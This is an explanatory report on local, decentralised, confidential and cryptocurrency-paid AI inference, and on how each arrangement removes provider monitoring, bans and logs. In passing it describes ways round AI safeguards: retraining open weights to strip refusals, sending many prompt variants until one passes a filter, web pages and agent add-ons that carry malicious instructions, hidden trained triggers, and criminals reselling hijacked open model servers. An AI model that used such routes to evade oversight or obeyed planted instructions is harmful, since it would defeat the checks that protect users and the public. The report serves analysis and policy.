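# Decentralised, self-hosted and cryptocurrency-paid AI inference and the oversight of deployed models

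## What is being proposed, and why?

Inference is the process of running a trained AI model to produce an answer, as distinct from training, the much longer computation that produces the model. Most people who use a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) open an account with a company and type into its website or app, and the company's computers run the model. The company can therefore read what people ask, refuse requests and close accounts. Much of the practical oversight of how people use these models depends on those powers.

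A loose collection of programmers, cryptographers and privacy campaigners wants to change the arrangement. Some run a model on their own computer. Others build networks in which strangers' machines answer requests for a fee, use special processors that keep a machine's operator from reading the prompts it handles, or design cryptocurrency payments that hide who is paying. Many supporters back more than one of these ideas, but each idea removes a different part of what the company can see or do. They are easiest to tell apart after following one request through the ordinary system.

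### One request, from account to log

Suppose someone with a paid ChatGPT account asks whether to see a doctor about a lump in the neck. OpenAI already knows a fair amount about this person before the question arrives. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) says the company collects account holders' names, contact details, dates of birth, payment information and transaction history. OpenAI also receives an internet address, device identifiers and the time from the browser or phone, and works out a rough location from the internet address. Providers ask some customers for more. Under Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, certain users must present a passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie. The company explains, "Being responsible with powerful technology starts with knowing who is using it." A provider can already turn people away at this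 stage, for example because they are too young or live in a country it does not serve.

The card payment ties the account to a person whose identity a bank has checked under know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require a business to verify who its customers are. OpenAI may keep payment records for accounting and disputes even after a customer deletes everything else.

Encryption protects a prompt on its way across the internet, but the provider's server has to decrypt it before the model can work on it. Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, describe chat messages as sitting in the cloud in plain text, open to inspection or storage. Inspection is routine, and OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that check content and behaviour for rule violations. They include classifiers (programs that sort text into suspect and harmless),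 language models that reason about content, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares an uploaded file with digital fingerprints of known illegal material. The rules make up the provider's usage policy, which states what people may use its models for. Provider monitoring means checking requests, answers and accounts against that policy, partly by machine and partly by human readers.

The model is also a checkpoint, because OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for instructions or planning that could enable violence, while still answering neutral questions about the subject. These refusals are encoded in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. ChatGPT's weights are closed, meaning that OpenAI keeps them on its own servers and outsiders can only send requests. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. The download includes any refusals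 the developer trained into the model, but not the developer's monitoring, which is separate from the weights. Anyone who has the weights can also retrain them, which can change the refusals.

The provider has another chance to intervene before the answer reaches the user. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* mentions warning the user, blocking the reply, and banning users for egregious behaviour. Anthropic reserves the right in its usage policy, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Safeguards Team Monitoring and Enforcement*, to block or modify outputs and to throttle, suspend or terminate access. Throttling, or rate-limiting, caps how many requests an account can send in a given time.

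Last, the exchange goes into a log. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes a chat from its storage within 30 days after a consumer deletes it. If automated systems flagged the chat as a violation, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. If the user allows training on the chat, the company may keep a de-identified copy for up to five years.

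Software developers reach the same models through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Some business customers using the API had terms under which Anthropic retained nothing, but the company ended this for its most capable models on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) requires every prompt and answer for these models to be retained for 30 days, including when the customer buys access through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. No employee can read the logs by default. A small set of approved reviewers can read them in some circumstances, such as after a flag, and each access is logged in a tamper-proof record.

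Anthropic's reason for the change is that some attacks look harmless when each request is viewed alone. Someone may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one gets through, and a state-sponsored espionage campaign may only become visible when software compares many requests. OpenAI similarly says that warning signs can be scattered over several conversations. Detecting this sort of misuse can depend more on linking requests than on the content of any one of them, and several of the privacy designs aim to prevent that linking.

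When software flags an account at OpenAI, a trained reviewer reads the conversation and its context. The company can then dismiss the flag, close the account and any others the person holds, or tell the police if it sees an imminent and credible danger to others. In February 2026, a case in Canada showed how this process can go wrong. Police alleged that an 18-year-old had killed eight people in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) revealed that OpenAI had known of the suspect's account. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that automated systems had flagged the account in June 2025. OpenAI closed it after a review, but reviewers did not see the credible and imminent planning that would have justified a referral to the police. The suspect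 also had a second account, which OpenAI found only after the suspect's name became public. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would now refer the first account to the police under its revised criteria.

Bans are far more common than referrals. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, along with 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material. The bans cover breaches of several sets of terms, including the rules on which countries Anthropic serves, so their number is a poor guide to how much harm the company prevented.

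### Four questions that people run together

Privacy, decentralisation and resistance to censorship are separate properties, though advocates tend to offer them as one package. Telling them apart means asking who owns the machine, who can read the prompt, who knows the payer and who can stop the service. For the person with the lump in the neck, the answer to all four questions is mainly OpenAI, with a cloud supplier and a card company also involved.

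Self-hosting means running an open-weight model on hardware the user owns or controls, and it changes all four answers. In a decentralised inference network, many independently owned machines, or nodes, run models for paying users under a shared protocol. Such a network changes mainly the first and last answers. Most users probably reach the nodes through a gateway, which is a website or reseller that passes requests along. Confidential inference runs the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor whose contents the operator should be unable to read, and it changes only the second answer.

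Anonymous payment changes the third. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers hold in common, so no single bank or company maintains it. Anyone can read the record on most blockchains, which makes ordinary cryptocurrency payments much less anonymous than their reputation suggests. Once an address is linked to a name, every payment from that address is linked to it too. Because the prices of most cryptocurrencies fluctuate, buyers of services often prefer stablecoins, which are tokens whose issuers aim to hold them at a fixed value, usually one US dollar.

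In *ZK API Usage Credits*, Crapis and Buterin want to keep the shared record without leaving a trail that links users to their queries. In their example, a user deposits 100 USDC, a dollar stablecoin, and makes 500 queries to a hosted model. The provider can verify that someone has paid for each query, but cannot link it to the depositor or to any other query. This unlinkability comes from zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

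| Arrangement | Who owns the machine? | Who can read the prompt? | Who knows the payer? | Who can stop the service? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hosted chatbot | The provider or its cloud supplier | The provider | The provider and the card company | The provider |
| Self-hosting | The user | The user, and anyone who gets into the machine | Nobody: there is no payment per request | The user |
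| Decentralised network | Many separate owners | The node that runs the request, and often the gateway | The gateway if it takes cards; otherwise the ledger holds a wallet address | No single node; a gateway can cut off its own customers |
| Confidential inference | The provider or its cloud supplier | By design, only the user | The provider, unless payment is anonymous too | The provider |
| Anonymous payment | Whoever runs the model, often one company | Whoever runs the model | By design, nobody | Whoever runs the model |

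An arrangement can therefore be private without being decentralised. One example is Confer, a chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, who founded the encrypted messenger Signal. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal's founder is building a private chatbot* reports that Confer encrypts conversations with a key that stays on the user's device, and that people with the technical skill can check which code the service is running. But a single operator runs Confer and could shut it down at any time.

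A user who moves from ChatGPT to a decentralised network in search of privacy could easily end up with less of it if the network uses no special hardware. Such a network sends the prompt to a stranger's computer, which has to process it in readable form. OpenAI and Anthropic publish retention periods and restrict which employees may look at prompts, while an anonymous node operator may have promised nothing.

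Designers can also combine the rows, which affects oversight. A provider that takes anonymous payment but reads prompts can still refuse a request, but it has no account to close afterwards. Crapis and Buterin propose a forfeitable deposit as a substitute. If the provider also moves the model into a TEE, it can no longer read what it is serving, so any content checks have to run inside the protected program.

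### Why people want out

The best-known advocate is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026), he writes that encrypted messaging and software that stores files on the user's device had just begun to improve people's privacy. He fears the public is about to undo that progress "by normalizing feeding your entire life to cloud-based AI." The timing is related to agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out long tasks instead of just answering questions. An agent that handles someone's email has access to far more personal information than a chatbot that answers occasional questions.

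Besides the provider's log, Buterin worries about malicious web pages that hijack an agent, accidents, and hidden triggers that a developer might have trained into a model. Running a model at home doesn't remove the last danger because, as he points out, almost all open models are open-weight and not open-source, so people can run them without having everything that went into making them. He also doesn't think home hardware is enough. He gave up on one hard programming problem with his local model and sent it to Claude. For harder tasks, he therefore proposes to keep using remote models with several protections: unlinkable payment, relay networks that hide the sender's internet address, TEEs, and a local model that strips private details from a query before it leaves the house.

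Conversations with AI can contain a lot of personal information. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) studied the complete ChatGPT histories of more than 1,000 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Personal information appeared in 34.5% of the users' messages, and the median user had revealed something identifying within the first 14% of their history. The study also found that conversations reveal traits that users never stated. The participants were willing to donate their chats to researchers, so they may well be less guarded than most people.

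This material can build up into a profile without anyone intending it, and advertising gives companies a reason to build one on purpose. OpenAI shows ads to users on its free and cheapest plans, and ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Privacy Policy*, which summarises OpenAI's September 2026 terms, lists those users' advertising history and interests among the data it collects. OpenAI said in May that it does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about people, but users have to take that on trust, which the advocates would prefer to avoid. Marlinspike objects, according to Gizmodo's *Signal's Founder Turns His Attention to AI's Privacy Problem*, that an interface should reflect what is going on underneath; Signal, for example, looks like a private conversation because it is one. Ken Liu and Erik Chi, doctoral students who created the Open Anonymity Project, argued for unlinkable inference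 on Brave's podcast *Your AI Chats Aren't Private (And How "Unlinkable Inference" Can Help)*, which also discussed the shortcomings of existing privacy modes.

A more recent worry is that chat logs can be used in court, though the favourite example gives little support to the argument for local models. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York, Jed Rakoff, ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that a defendant's exchanges with Claude were not privileged, so prosecutors could use them. Blockworks' *Your chatbot keeps receipts*, a cryptocurrency newsletter, connected the case with Buterin's argument for local models, writing that "Anthropic can't share chat logs it doesn't have." But Anthropic had not shared any. FBI agents found the 31 documents on devices they had seized from a house in Dallas, according to Bloomberg Law's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026).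 A local model would have left its files on the same devices. According to Orrick's *Court Rules AI Conversations Are Not Privileged* (2026), one of the judge's grounds was that an AI tool holds no law licence and so cannot be anyone's lawyer, which is equally true of a model on a laptop.

The newsletter's writer also supposed that prosecutors could probably get logs from the companies just by asking. OpenAI (2026), in its policy on government requests, says it will hand over user data only under valid legal process or in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. Its privacy policy leaves more room for disclosures on its own initiative, for instance if the company decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms. The underlying fear is reasonable, because a court can order a company to produce logs stored on its servers, though *Heppner* is not an example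 of this.

Some advocates care more about who is allowed to use a model than about who reads the prompts. The Ethereum Foundation (2025), the non-profit that supports Ethereum's development, defends privacy as protecting the freedom to think, communicate and transact "without surveillance or coercion." Private companies write their own usage policies and can change them at will. Bans also affect people who did nothing wrong. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, roughly one for every nine or ten appeals. Another version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists opening an account from an unsupported location as a ground for a ban, which is unrelated to what the person asked.

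Large institutions can lose access as well. On 27 February 2026, ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, recorded in *Anthropic API Usage Policy* that US federal agencies and defence contractors using Claude would have to find alternatives. Individual subscribers have a milder version of the problem. In *Conversations-32*, the newsletter writer figue calls them hostage to whatever caps and prices the laboratories set.

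Some researchers also propose decentralisation as a way to spread power over AI more widely. In *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, Singh, Lu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab argue that the present course leaves large-scale AI under the control of a few companies that lock users into their platforms. As a result, a small group of people makes decisions about AI services for the rest of the world. They would prefer something like the web, where anyone who follows the shared standards can take part.

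Much of Singh and colleagues' case concerns training on data that hospitals or banks cannot pool, and only some of it carries over to inference. A network of independent nodes may spread out the running of models but still depend on the few developers that can afford to train them. The researchers also acknowledge that it is hard to assign blame when something goes wrong in a decentralised system, and that such systems tend to re-centralise, as cryptocurrency did around a handful of large exchanges.

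### Does anyone want it?

Crapis and Buterin published their payment proposal on Ethereum Research, a forum for technical work on Ethereum. One of the first replies called it nice computer science for which "there is really no market" and suggested a basic market study. The critic argued that people who truly want privacy will run their own hardware, as will governments, and that large companies already keep their data with Google or Microsoft and lose nothing more by using those firms' models. The critic also said that OpenAI sells credits perfectly well without a blockchain.

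The other side's reply was mostly about cost. Another participant, who does run models at home, estimated that hosting a top model would cost around $50,000 and had no use for such a machine most of the day. A much higher estimate, from figue, is that matching a $2,400-a-year subscription would take $250,000 of hardware, about twenty times the price even when spread over five years. If either estimate is near the truth, some people who want privacy can't afford the hardware, and a shared service with anonymous payment would suit them. The critic expects specialised chips to make inference very cheap, which would help with open-weight models but would not give users the weights of closed ones.

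It is unclear how many people fall into this gap. A few users in the thread say they would prefer such a service, but the forum is likely to attract people with that preference. Zaman and Garimella's subjects readily typed personal details into ChatGPT, which could mean that they didn't mind or that they had no idea where the text went. Supporters expect a slow start. One hopes that small privacy-minded sellers such as Venice and PPQ will adopt the scheme first, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google will follow only if they begin to lose customers.

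The same critic also objected, on more technical grounds, that over time the prompts will reveal who the user is, whatever the payment system does. This objection has become harder to dismiss. In *Automated Deanonymization is Here*, jefftk (2026) recalls writing custom code in 2023 to identify who had written forum posts. By April 2026, the equivalent was asking a chatbot to guess who wrote a paragraph, and the journalist Kelsey Piper had reported that Claude Opus 4.7 recognised her from short snippets.

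Defenders of the proposal replied that hiding the payer and hiding the text are separate problems, and that TEEs can solve the second. One also argued that unlinkability is valuable by itself. A provider that sees one question about a local restaurant and another about overthrowing the Iranian government cannot tell that the same person sent both. This holds as long as neither question reveals too much about its author, which is plausible for a short query but not for a year of medical worries.

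The critic also argued that know-your-customer and anti-money-laundering rules would prevent OpenAI from adopting the scheme even if it wanted to, and that a market where anonymous agents sell services to each other would fill up with "really bad agents" until society stopped it. Another participant asked how a provider trying to run a legal business would handle its tax forms. The supporters said much less about these legal questions than about cost or cryptography. Anthropic, meanwhile, has begun asking some of its users to prove their identity with a passport.

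## What can a person run on their own computer?

An expensive laptop can run a useful language model, though not one of the best. The person with the lump in the neck could ask such a model their question without any company seeing it. They would first download the model's weights, most likely from Hugging Face, which hosts most of the freely downloadable models, according to *The Hardware Stood Still*. A separate program then loads the weights into memory and passes questions to the model. After that, the model itself needs no internet connection.

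### Memory and speed

The weights have to fit in the computer's memory. The memory they need, in bytes, is the number of parameters (another word for the weights) times the number of bits that store each one, divided by eight. Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits, and people who run models at home usually round them to about 4 bits, which is called quantisation. At 4 bits, 35 billion parameters need about 17.5 GB, 122 billion about 61 GB and a trillion about 500 GB.

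Rounding makes the model slightly worse. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) puts the typical loss at 1 to 3 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmark tests on which the best laptop model scored 47 in May. Actual files are also a little bigger than the calculated size. For example, a 35-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, takes up 19 GB. The conversation needs memory too, and long documents slow the model down. Generation on recent MacBooks slows by 30 to 50 percent past about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

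Speed depends largely on how fast the memory can deliver the weights. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the processor has to read every weight the model uses. Dividing the memory's speed by the amount of data read per token gives an upper limit on tokens per second. In Hugging Face's example, a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits requires reading about 40 GB per token. The memory of a 2024 MacBook Pro delivers 546 GB per second, so the limit is about 14 tokens per second, and the actual speed is 8 to 12.

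Newer models get around this with a design called mixture of experts. The weights are divided into many groups, and a small routing component picks a few groups for each token. All the weights still have to be in memory, but the processor reads only the chosen ones. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion per token, and it runs at 40 to 60 tokens per second on the same MacBook. Memory speed alone would allow well over 100 tokens per second, so other factors limit speed when the processor reads so few weights per token.

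Buterin's measurements of two sizes of Qwen3.5 on three machines, reported in *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, are a good check on the above. The table adds memory calculations and a hypothetical trillion-parameter model.

| Model | Memory at 4 bits | Laptop with Nvidia 5090 (24 GB) | Laptop with AMD Ryzen AI Max Pro (128 GB) | Nvidia DGX Spark desktop (128 GB) |
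|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion | 17.5 GB | 90 tokens per second | 51 | 60 |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion | 61 GB | Does not fit | 18 | 22 |
| A trillion parameters | 500 GB | Would not fit | Would not fit | Would not fit |

The sizes are as expected, and the smaller model barely fit on the 24 GB machine. Ollama, a popular program for running models, could not fit it onto the graphics chip, but a leaner program called llama-server could. The speeds make sense only for a mixture of experts. Reading all 17.5 GB for every token, at 51 tokens per second, would take nearly 900 GB per second of memory bandwidth, and the newest MacBook Pro has 614. The next version's full name is Qwen3.6 35B A3B, in which "A3B" means 3 billion active parameters.

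Buyers must therefore choose between a little fast memory and a lot of slower memory. Buterin finds anything below 50 tokens per second too annoying to use, which rules out the 122-billion-parameter model on every machine he tried. He was unimpressed by Nvidia's DGX Spark, sold as a desk-sized AI supercomputer, which ran the smaller model more slowly than a good gaming laptop. More patient users might reasonably choose the bigger model.

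### What worked and what failed

Buterin got a working flashcard app from the 35-billion-parameter model with a single request, and then a game of Snake. He considers laptops, and even phones, already good enough for transcription, summaries, translation and grammar checking. His transcription tool didn't need the graphics chip. The Nvidia laptop took about a minute to generate each picture and about 15 minutes to generate a five-second video.

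Specialised models can be smaller still. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis even without a mobile signal.

Buterin's local model, Qwen, did badly on unfamiliar problems. He wanted a piece of cryptography called BLS-12-381 hash-to-point written in Vyper, a language for programs on Ethereum. He tried repeatedly to get Qwen to correct its mistakes, went back to writing the code by hand, and gave up. He then sent the problem to Claude, which solved it on the first attempt. He also doesn't think a laptop model can work as an agent that keeps improving a codebase unattended.

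Some failures are harder to notice. Buterin's local agent gave the walking distance from Paris to Rome and back as 312.5 km, when the real figure is 2,768 km. He caught the error, but a user asking about a lump in the neck might not catch a comparable one. A local model's answer can be private but worse, and for medical questions the loss of quality could easily matter more than who keeps the log.

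Even when the model runs on a person's own computer, an agent that looks things up online sends its searches to other companies, and these can reveal much of what the prompt would have. Partly for this reason, Buterin keeps a copy of Wikipedia and assorted manuals on his own disk. He had not yet built a search tool that hides who is searching.

These are one person's trials of one family of models, and he is far more skilled than most users. Qwen has also improved since. Qwen3.6 27B takes up only 15 GB but scores 46 on Hugging Face's list from May, one point below the best model that fits on a 128 GB MacBook Pro.

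Hugging Face used that list to argue that local AI is advancing at more than twice the pace of Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. The most expensive MacBook Pro had 128 GB of memory in both May 2024 and May 2026, while the score of the best model it could hold rose from 10 to 47. The improvement is real, but its rate can't be compared directly with growth in transistor counts, because a benchmark score of 20 doesn't mean twice the ability of a score of 10. The scores also come from full-precision versions running on servers. The top model on the list, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fits on a laptop only after someone rounds most of its weights to about 2 bits, which probably lowers its score by more than its one-point lead.

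### How far behind is a home model?

The best open-weight model is fairly close behind the best closed one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) scored open models on a common index and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached each score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

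Kimi had been only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so any single figure depends on the date of measurement. Raschka also notes that the labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones are mostly longer in cybersecurity, where a gap gives defenders time to prepare. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026), a comparison for the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives its score as 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The leading closed models scored 171. The brief advises caution because some scores rest on only a few tests. The comparison also predates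 the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests on an earlier version, GLM-5.2, released in June. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts these models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber skills, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks and the 7-month figure from long simulated attacks on computer networks, which AISI treats as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result on cyber skills. It matched GLM-5.2's cyber skills with those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and its overall ability with that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

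Benchmarks probably make open models look somewhat better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or not. Epoch's staff also gave six leading models 11 tasks from their own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. According to Mantell and Stewart, the closed models did best on well-defined tasks like coding and data analysis, while the open ones struggled even with those.

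These figures describe the best open model of any size, which hardly anybody can run at home. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters and would need about 550 GB at 4 bits. That is more than four times the memory of Buterin's larger machines, or the graphics memory of 23 laptops like his smaller one. This helps explain figue's figure of $250,000 for a home setup that matches a top subscription. A laptop owner has to wait for open models to catch up with closed ones, and then for somebody to fit similar ability into a much smaller model.

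*Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (Epoch AI, 2025) gives the best estimate of this longer wait. It found that models that fit on a single top gaming card costing under $2,500 matched the best closed models of 6 to 12 months before. Epoch warned that the lag in practice may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks. The estimate is also more than a year old, as the newest closed model in the comparison was GPT-5, from August 2025. Both the closed models and the models that fit on a gaming card have changed since then, so 6 to 12 months is best read as a rough guide.

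A year's lag matters little to someone who wants a letter translated, but it matters much more for long programming jobs and for misuse that only the newest models make possible.

### Oversight without a provider

Most of the checks OpenAI applied to the lump-in-the-neck question do not exist when a model runs on a home computer. If the suspect in the Tumbler Ridge case had run one that way, there would have been no account to flag and no company to decide whether to call the police.

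According to AISI, developers cannot restore these checks later because monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access to the model, which developers permanently give up when they publish the weights. They can't withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous or fix a weakness in copies that people already have. AISI also counts this permanence as a benefit of open weights, since no provider can change or retire a model that someone depends on. It lists private hosting as another benefit and uses open weights in some of its own safety research.

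Downloaded models keep their trained refusals. When Buterin tested his email agent with a scam message, the local model refused the first time and the second time told him to "reconsider before sending this email." But AISI points out that people who have the weights can often remove this training easily. Refusals also vary between developers. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in its comparison.

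Hugging Face, the download site, can also remove a model or restrict who may download it. Because it hosts so many models, a removal would probably deter casual users. But it cannot recall copies people have already downloaded, and they can share those copies with others. It also never receives the prompts given to these copies, so it cannot tell whether someone is using a model for translation or fraud.

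The most permissive licences contain none of the rules on use found in a provider's usage policy. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) separates models that are only open-weight from those under a recognised open-source licence, such as Apache or MIT. The standard definition of open source, which Mozilla sets out, forbids licences that discriminate against any field of endeavour. GLM-5.2 was released under the MIT licence, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), so Z.ai has no contractual grounds to object to what people do with it. Other developers write licences that forbid certain uses, but they would have to discover a breach before they could sue.

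Sokhansanj (2025) argues in *Local AI Governance* that existing safeguards and rules assume large companies running data centres, and that models on personal computers are "invisible to regulators." This is right about rules that work through a provider. It is less convincing about the criminal law, because fraud is still a crime when the model used to commit it runs on a laptop. Police can also seize the laptop, much as the FBI seized the devices in *Heppner*. The bigger problem with home models is that investigators usually have to start from the harm or a tip, whereas a provider can sometimes notice a plan before anyone acts on it.

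Sokhansanj also sees benefits in local AI and proposes ways to preserve them, including tools that track where content came from, computing environments with safety settings the user can adjust, and limited legal protection for those who take part responsibly. Computer owners could switch off the first two, so these measures would help careful users more than they would stop determined ones.

Careful users need help because a home model has no provider's security team monitoring it. Buterin quotes security researchers who found malicious instructions in roughly 15% of the add-ons they examined for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. He runs his own agents in a sandbox, where they can see only the files he has chosen. His email program lets an agent read messages and write to him, but he must confirm anything addressed to someone else. He tells readers not to assume that his setup is secure.

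### Servers left open

Buterin suggests that people who can't afford a good laptop pool money with friends to buy one powerful machine and connect to it over the internet. This is sensible, but it adds a risk compared with running a model on a single laptop. Programs such as llama-server and Ollama accept requests from other software. If the owner allows requests from the internet without setting a password, a stranger who finds the address can use the model.

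Many owners seem to have done this. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, meaning addresses where software accepts requests. Only 2% had an ordinary web login check. Some of the others may have had different protection, so they were not necessarily all open to anyone. The security company Intruder tested this by sending "Hello" to exposed Ollama servers, and found that a surprising number had a model connected and required no login.

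Other counts are much higher. In January, The Hacker News (2026) reported that a study by the security firms SentinelOne and Censys had found 175,000 exposed Ollama servers. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Censys found 267,915 servers exposing AI-related software in July, up 63% in nine months. Most of those were not chatbots, and 113,926 ran n8n, a tool that connects AI models to services such as Slack and Google Drive. The surveys count different things, so the drop from 175,000 to 36,769 doesn't mean that owners have been closing their servers. Censys cautions that exposure alone does not prove a system is vulnerable.

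The Hacker News describes a scheme, named Operation Bizarre Bazaar by the firm Pillar Security, in which criminals looked for open AI servers and sold discounted access to them while the owners paid the bills. SC Media reported that 48% of the Ollama hosts in the study by SentinelOne and Censys could call tools, which can mean running code or using other online services. The researchers considered a tool-using server with weak login checks the most serious risk they found.

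A hijacked server is in some ways worse for oversight than a model on the user's own laptop. The hijacker can use a powerful machine without buying it. There is no customer account to close, and any logs are on the computer of an owner who may not know about the hijacking. If the server uses tools, its actions on the internet appear to come from the owner.

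## How do decentralised networks run a model, and how is the work checked?

Someone whose laptop can't run a good model can use other people's machines through a decentralised inference network. Some networks split one large model across many machines, others run a whole model on each machine, and others only rent out machines and leave the customer to install a model. The arrangement affects how fast answers arrive, who can read the question and who could refuse to answer it.

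### One model across many machines

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer turns a list of numbers into another list, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. Because the layers run in a fixed order, one machine can hold the first ten, another the next ten, and so on. Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues built Petals, a system of this kind that runs on volunteers' machines (*Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, 2023).

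If the person with the lump in the neck used Petals, their computer would convert the question into numbers and pick a chain of servers that together hold every layer of the model. It tries to pick the fastest chain, based on the speeds that servers announce and the network delays it measures. Activations pass along the chain, and the user's computer turns the final result into one token. This repeats for each new token. The user's computer keeps copies of what it sent, so if a server disappears, it can bring a replacement up to date.

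The volunteers give their computing time for free. A server's owner can refuse to take part, but the user's software then finds another server with the same layers. The user's question is not private, even though no server receives it as text. Delphi Digital (2026), a cryptocurrency research firm, cites research that reconstructed prompts from activations with over 90% accuracy.

Petals depends on its participants' goodwill. *An Open, Decentralized, and Scalable Framework for Large Language Model Inference* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) outlines a version for strangers who may cheat. It was submitted as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, and that draft was set to expire on 3 September 2026. Nodes lock up a stake and sign a promise to run certain layers by a deadline. A node that returns wrong or late results loses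 some of its stake, a penalty called slashing. A node's record also affects how much work it gets and how much that work pays.

The draft does not specify a pricing system or guarantee that activations will be hidden from the nodes. Its software picks nodes based on the deadline and their past performance. A node could presumably turn down a task, but if it accepted one and then stopped because its owner disliked the content, it would miss the deadline and could lose money.

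### Distance and speed

When a model is split across machines, each token has to pass through all of them before work on the next can begin. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026) measured how much time this network communication takes in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*. They spread a 30-billion-parameter model over three graphics cards, first inside a data centre and then in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. Communication took up 17.8% of the time in the data centre and 56.6% over the internet.

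That test handled 32 requests together, so each step sent 416 KB from one machine to the next. A single conversation would send about 13 KB per step, and at that size the connection's delay matters much more than its capacity. In tests by Borzunov and colleagues, cutting the capacity to a tenth left Llama 2 70B's speed unchanged at 2.29 tokens per second, while adding a 100-millisecond round trip reduced it to 1.57.

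They also ran BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, on 14 servers across Europe and North America. It generated 0.83 tokens per second, against 2.46 on one server with three data-centre chips, partly because the 14 servers had weaker chips. A single card working alone would generate at most 0.18 tokens per second, because it would have to keep moving layers in and out of ordinary memory. Petals' *Run LLMs at home, BitTorrent-style* advertises up to 6 tokens per second for Llama 2 70B, far below the 50 that Buterin wants.

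Newer projects reduce the waiting by guessing ahead. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one trip and keeps those before the first mistake. This works because a model can check existing text in parallel but must write new text in sequence. In *Shard*, leyten reports using this method to run the 744-billion-parameter model GLM-5.2 on seven high-end cards in six US states. Guessing ahead at first raised the speed only from 1.87 to 1.99 tokens per second. The large improvement came from sending new guesses before the results of earlier ones had returned, which, together with a faster guessing model, raised the speed to about 30 tokens per second.

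The project published card identifiers, network delays and fingerprints of the output so that others can check the result. Delphi Digital still wants outsiders to confirm it with many users at once, and earlier results give good reason for caution. When Chen and colleagues handled 32 requests together over a 250-megabit connection, guessing ahead lowered the total speed from 95 to 75 tokens per second, because rejected guesses also have to cross the network. Their best result across California, New Jersey and Canada, without guessing, was 108 tokens per second in total, or about 3.4 per request. The start-up Gradient reports in *Parallax* (2025) that seven gaming cards running a 32-billion-parameter model together completed 0.40 requests per second in one test, or one every two and a half seconds, against 0.11 per second for an older system.

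Data centres are much faster than this. SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5.2 on MI355X* (2026) measured 10,382 tokens per second from each chip while every user received 50 tokens per second. The two results can't be compared exactly, because the workload differed from leyten's and the total may include text the model reads as well as text it writes. For now, split networks are best suited to work that can wait, such as processing many documents overnight, which is the use Chen and colleagues have in mind.

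### A whole model on each machine

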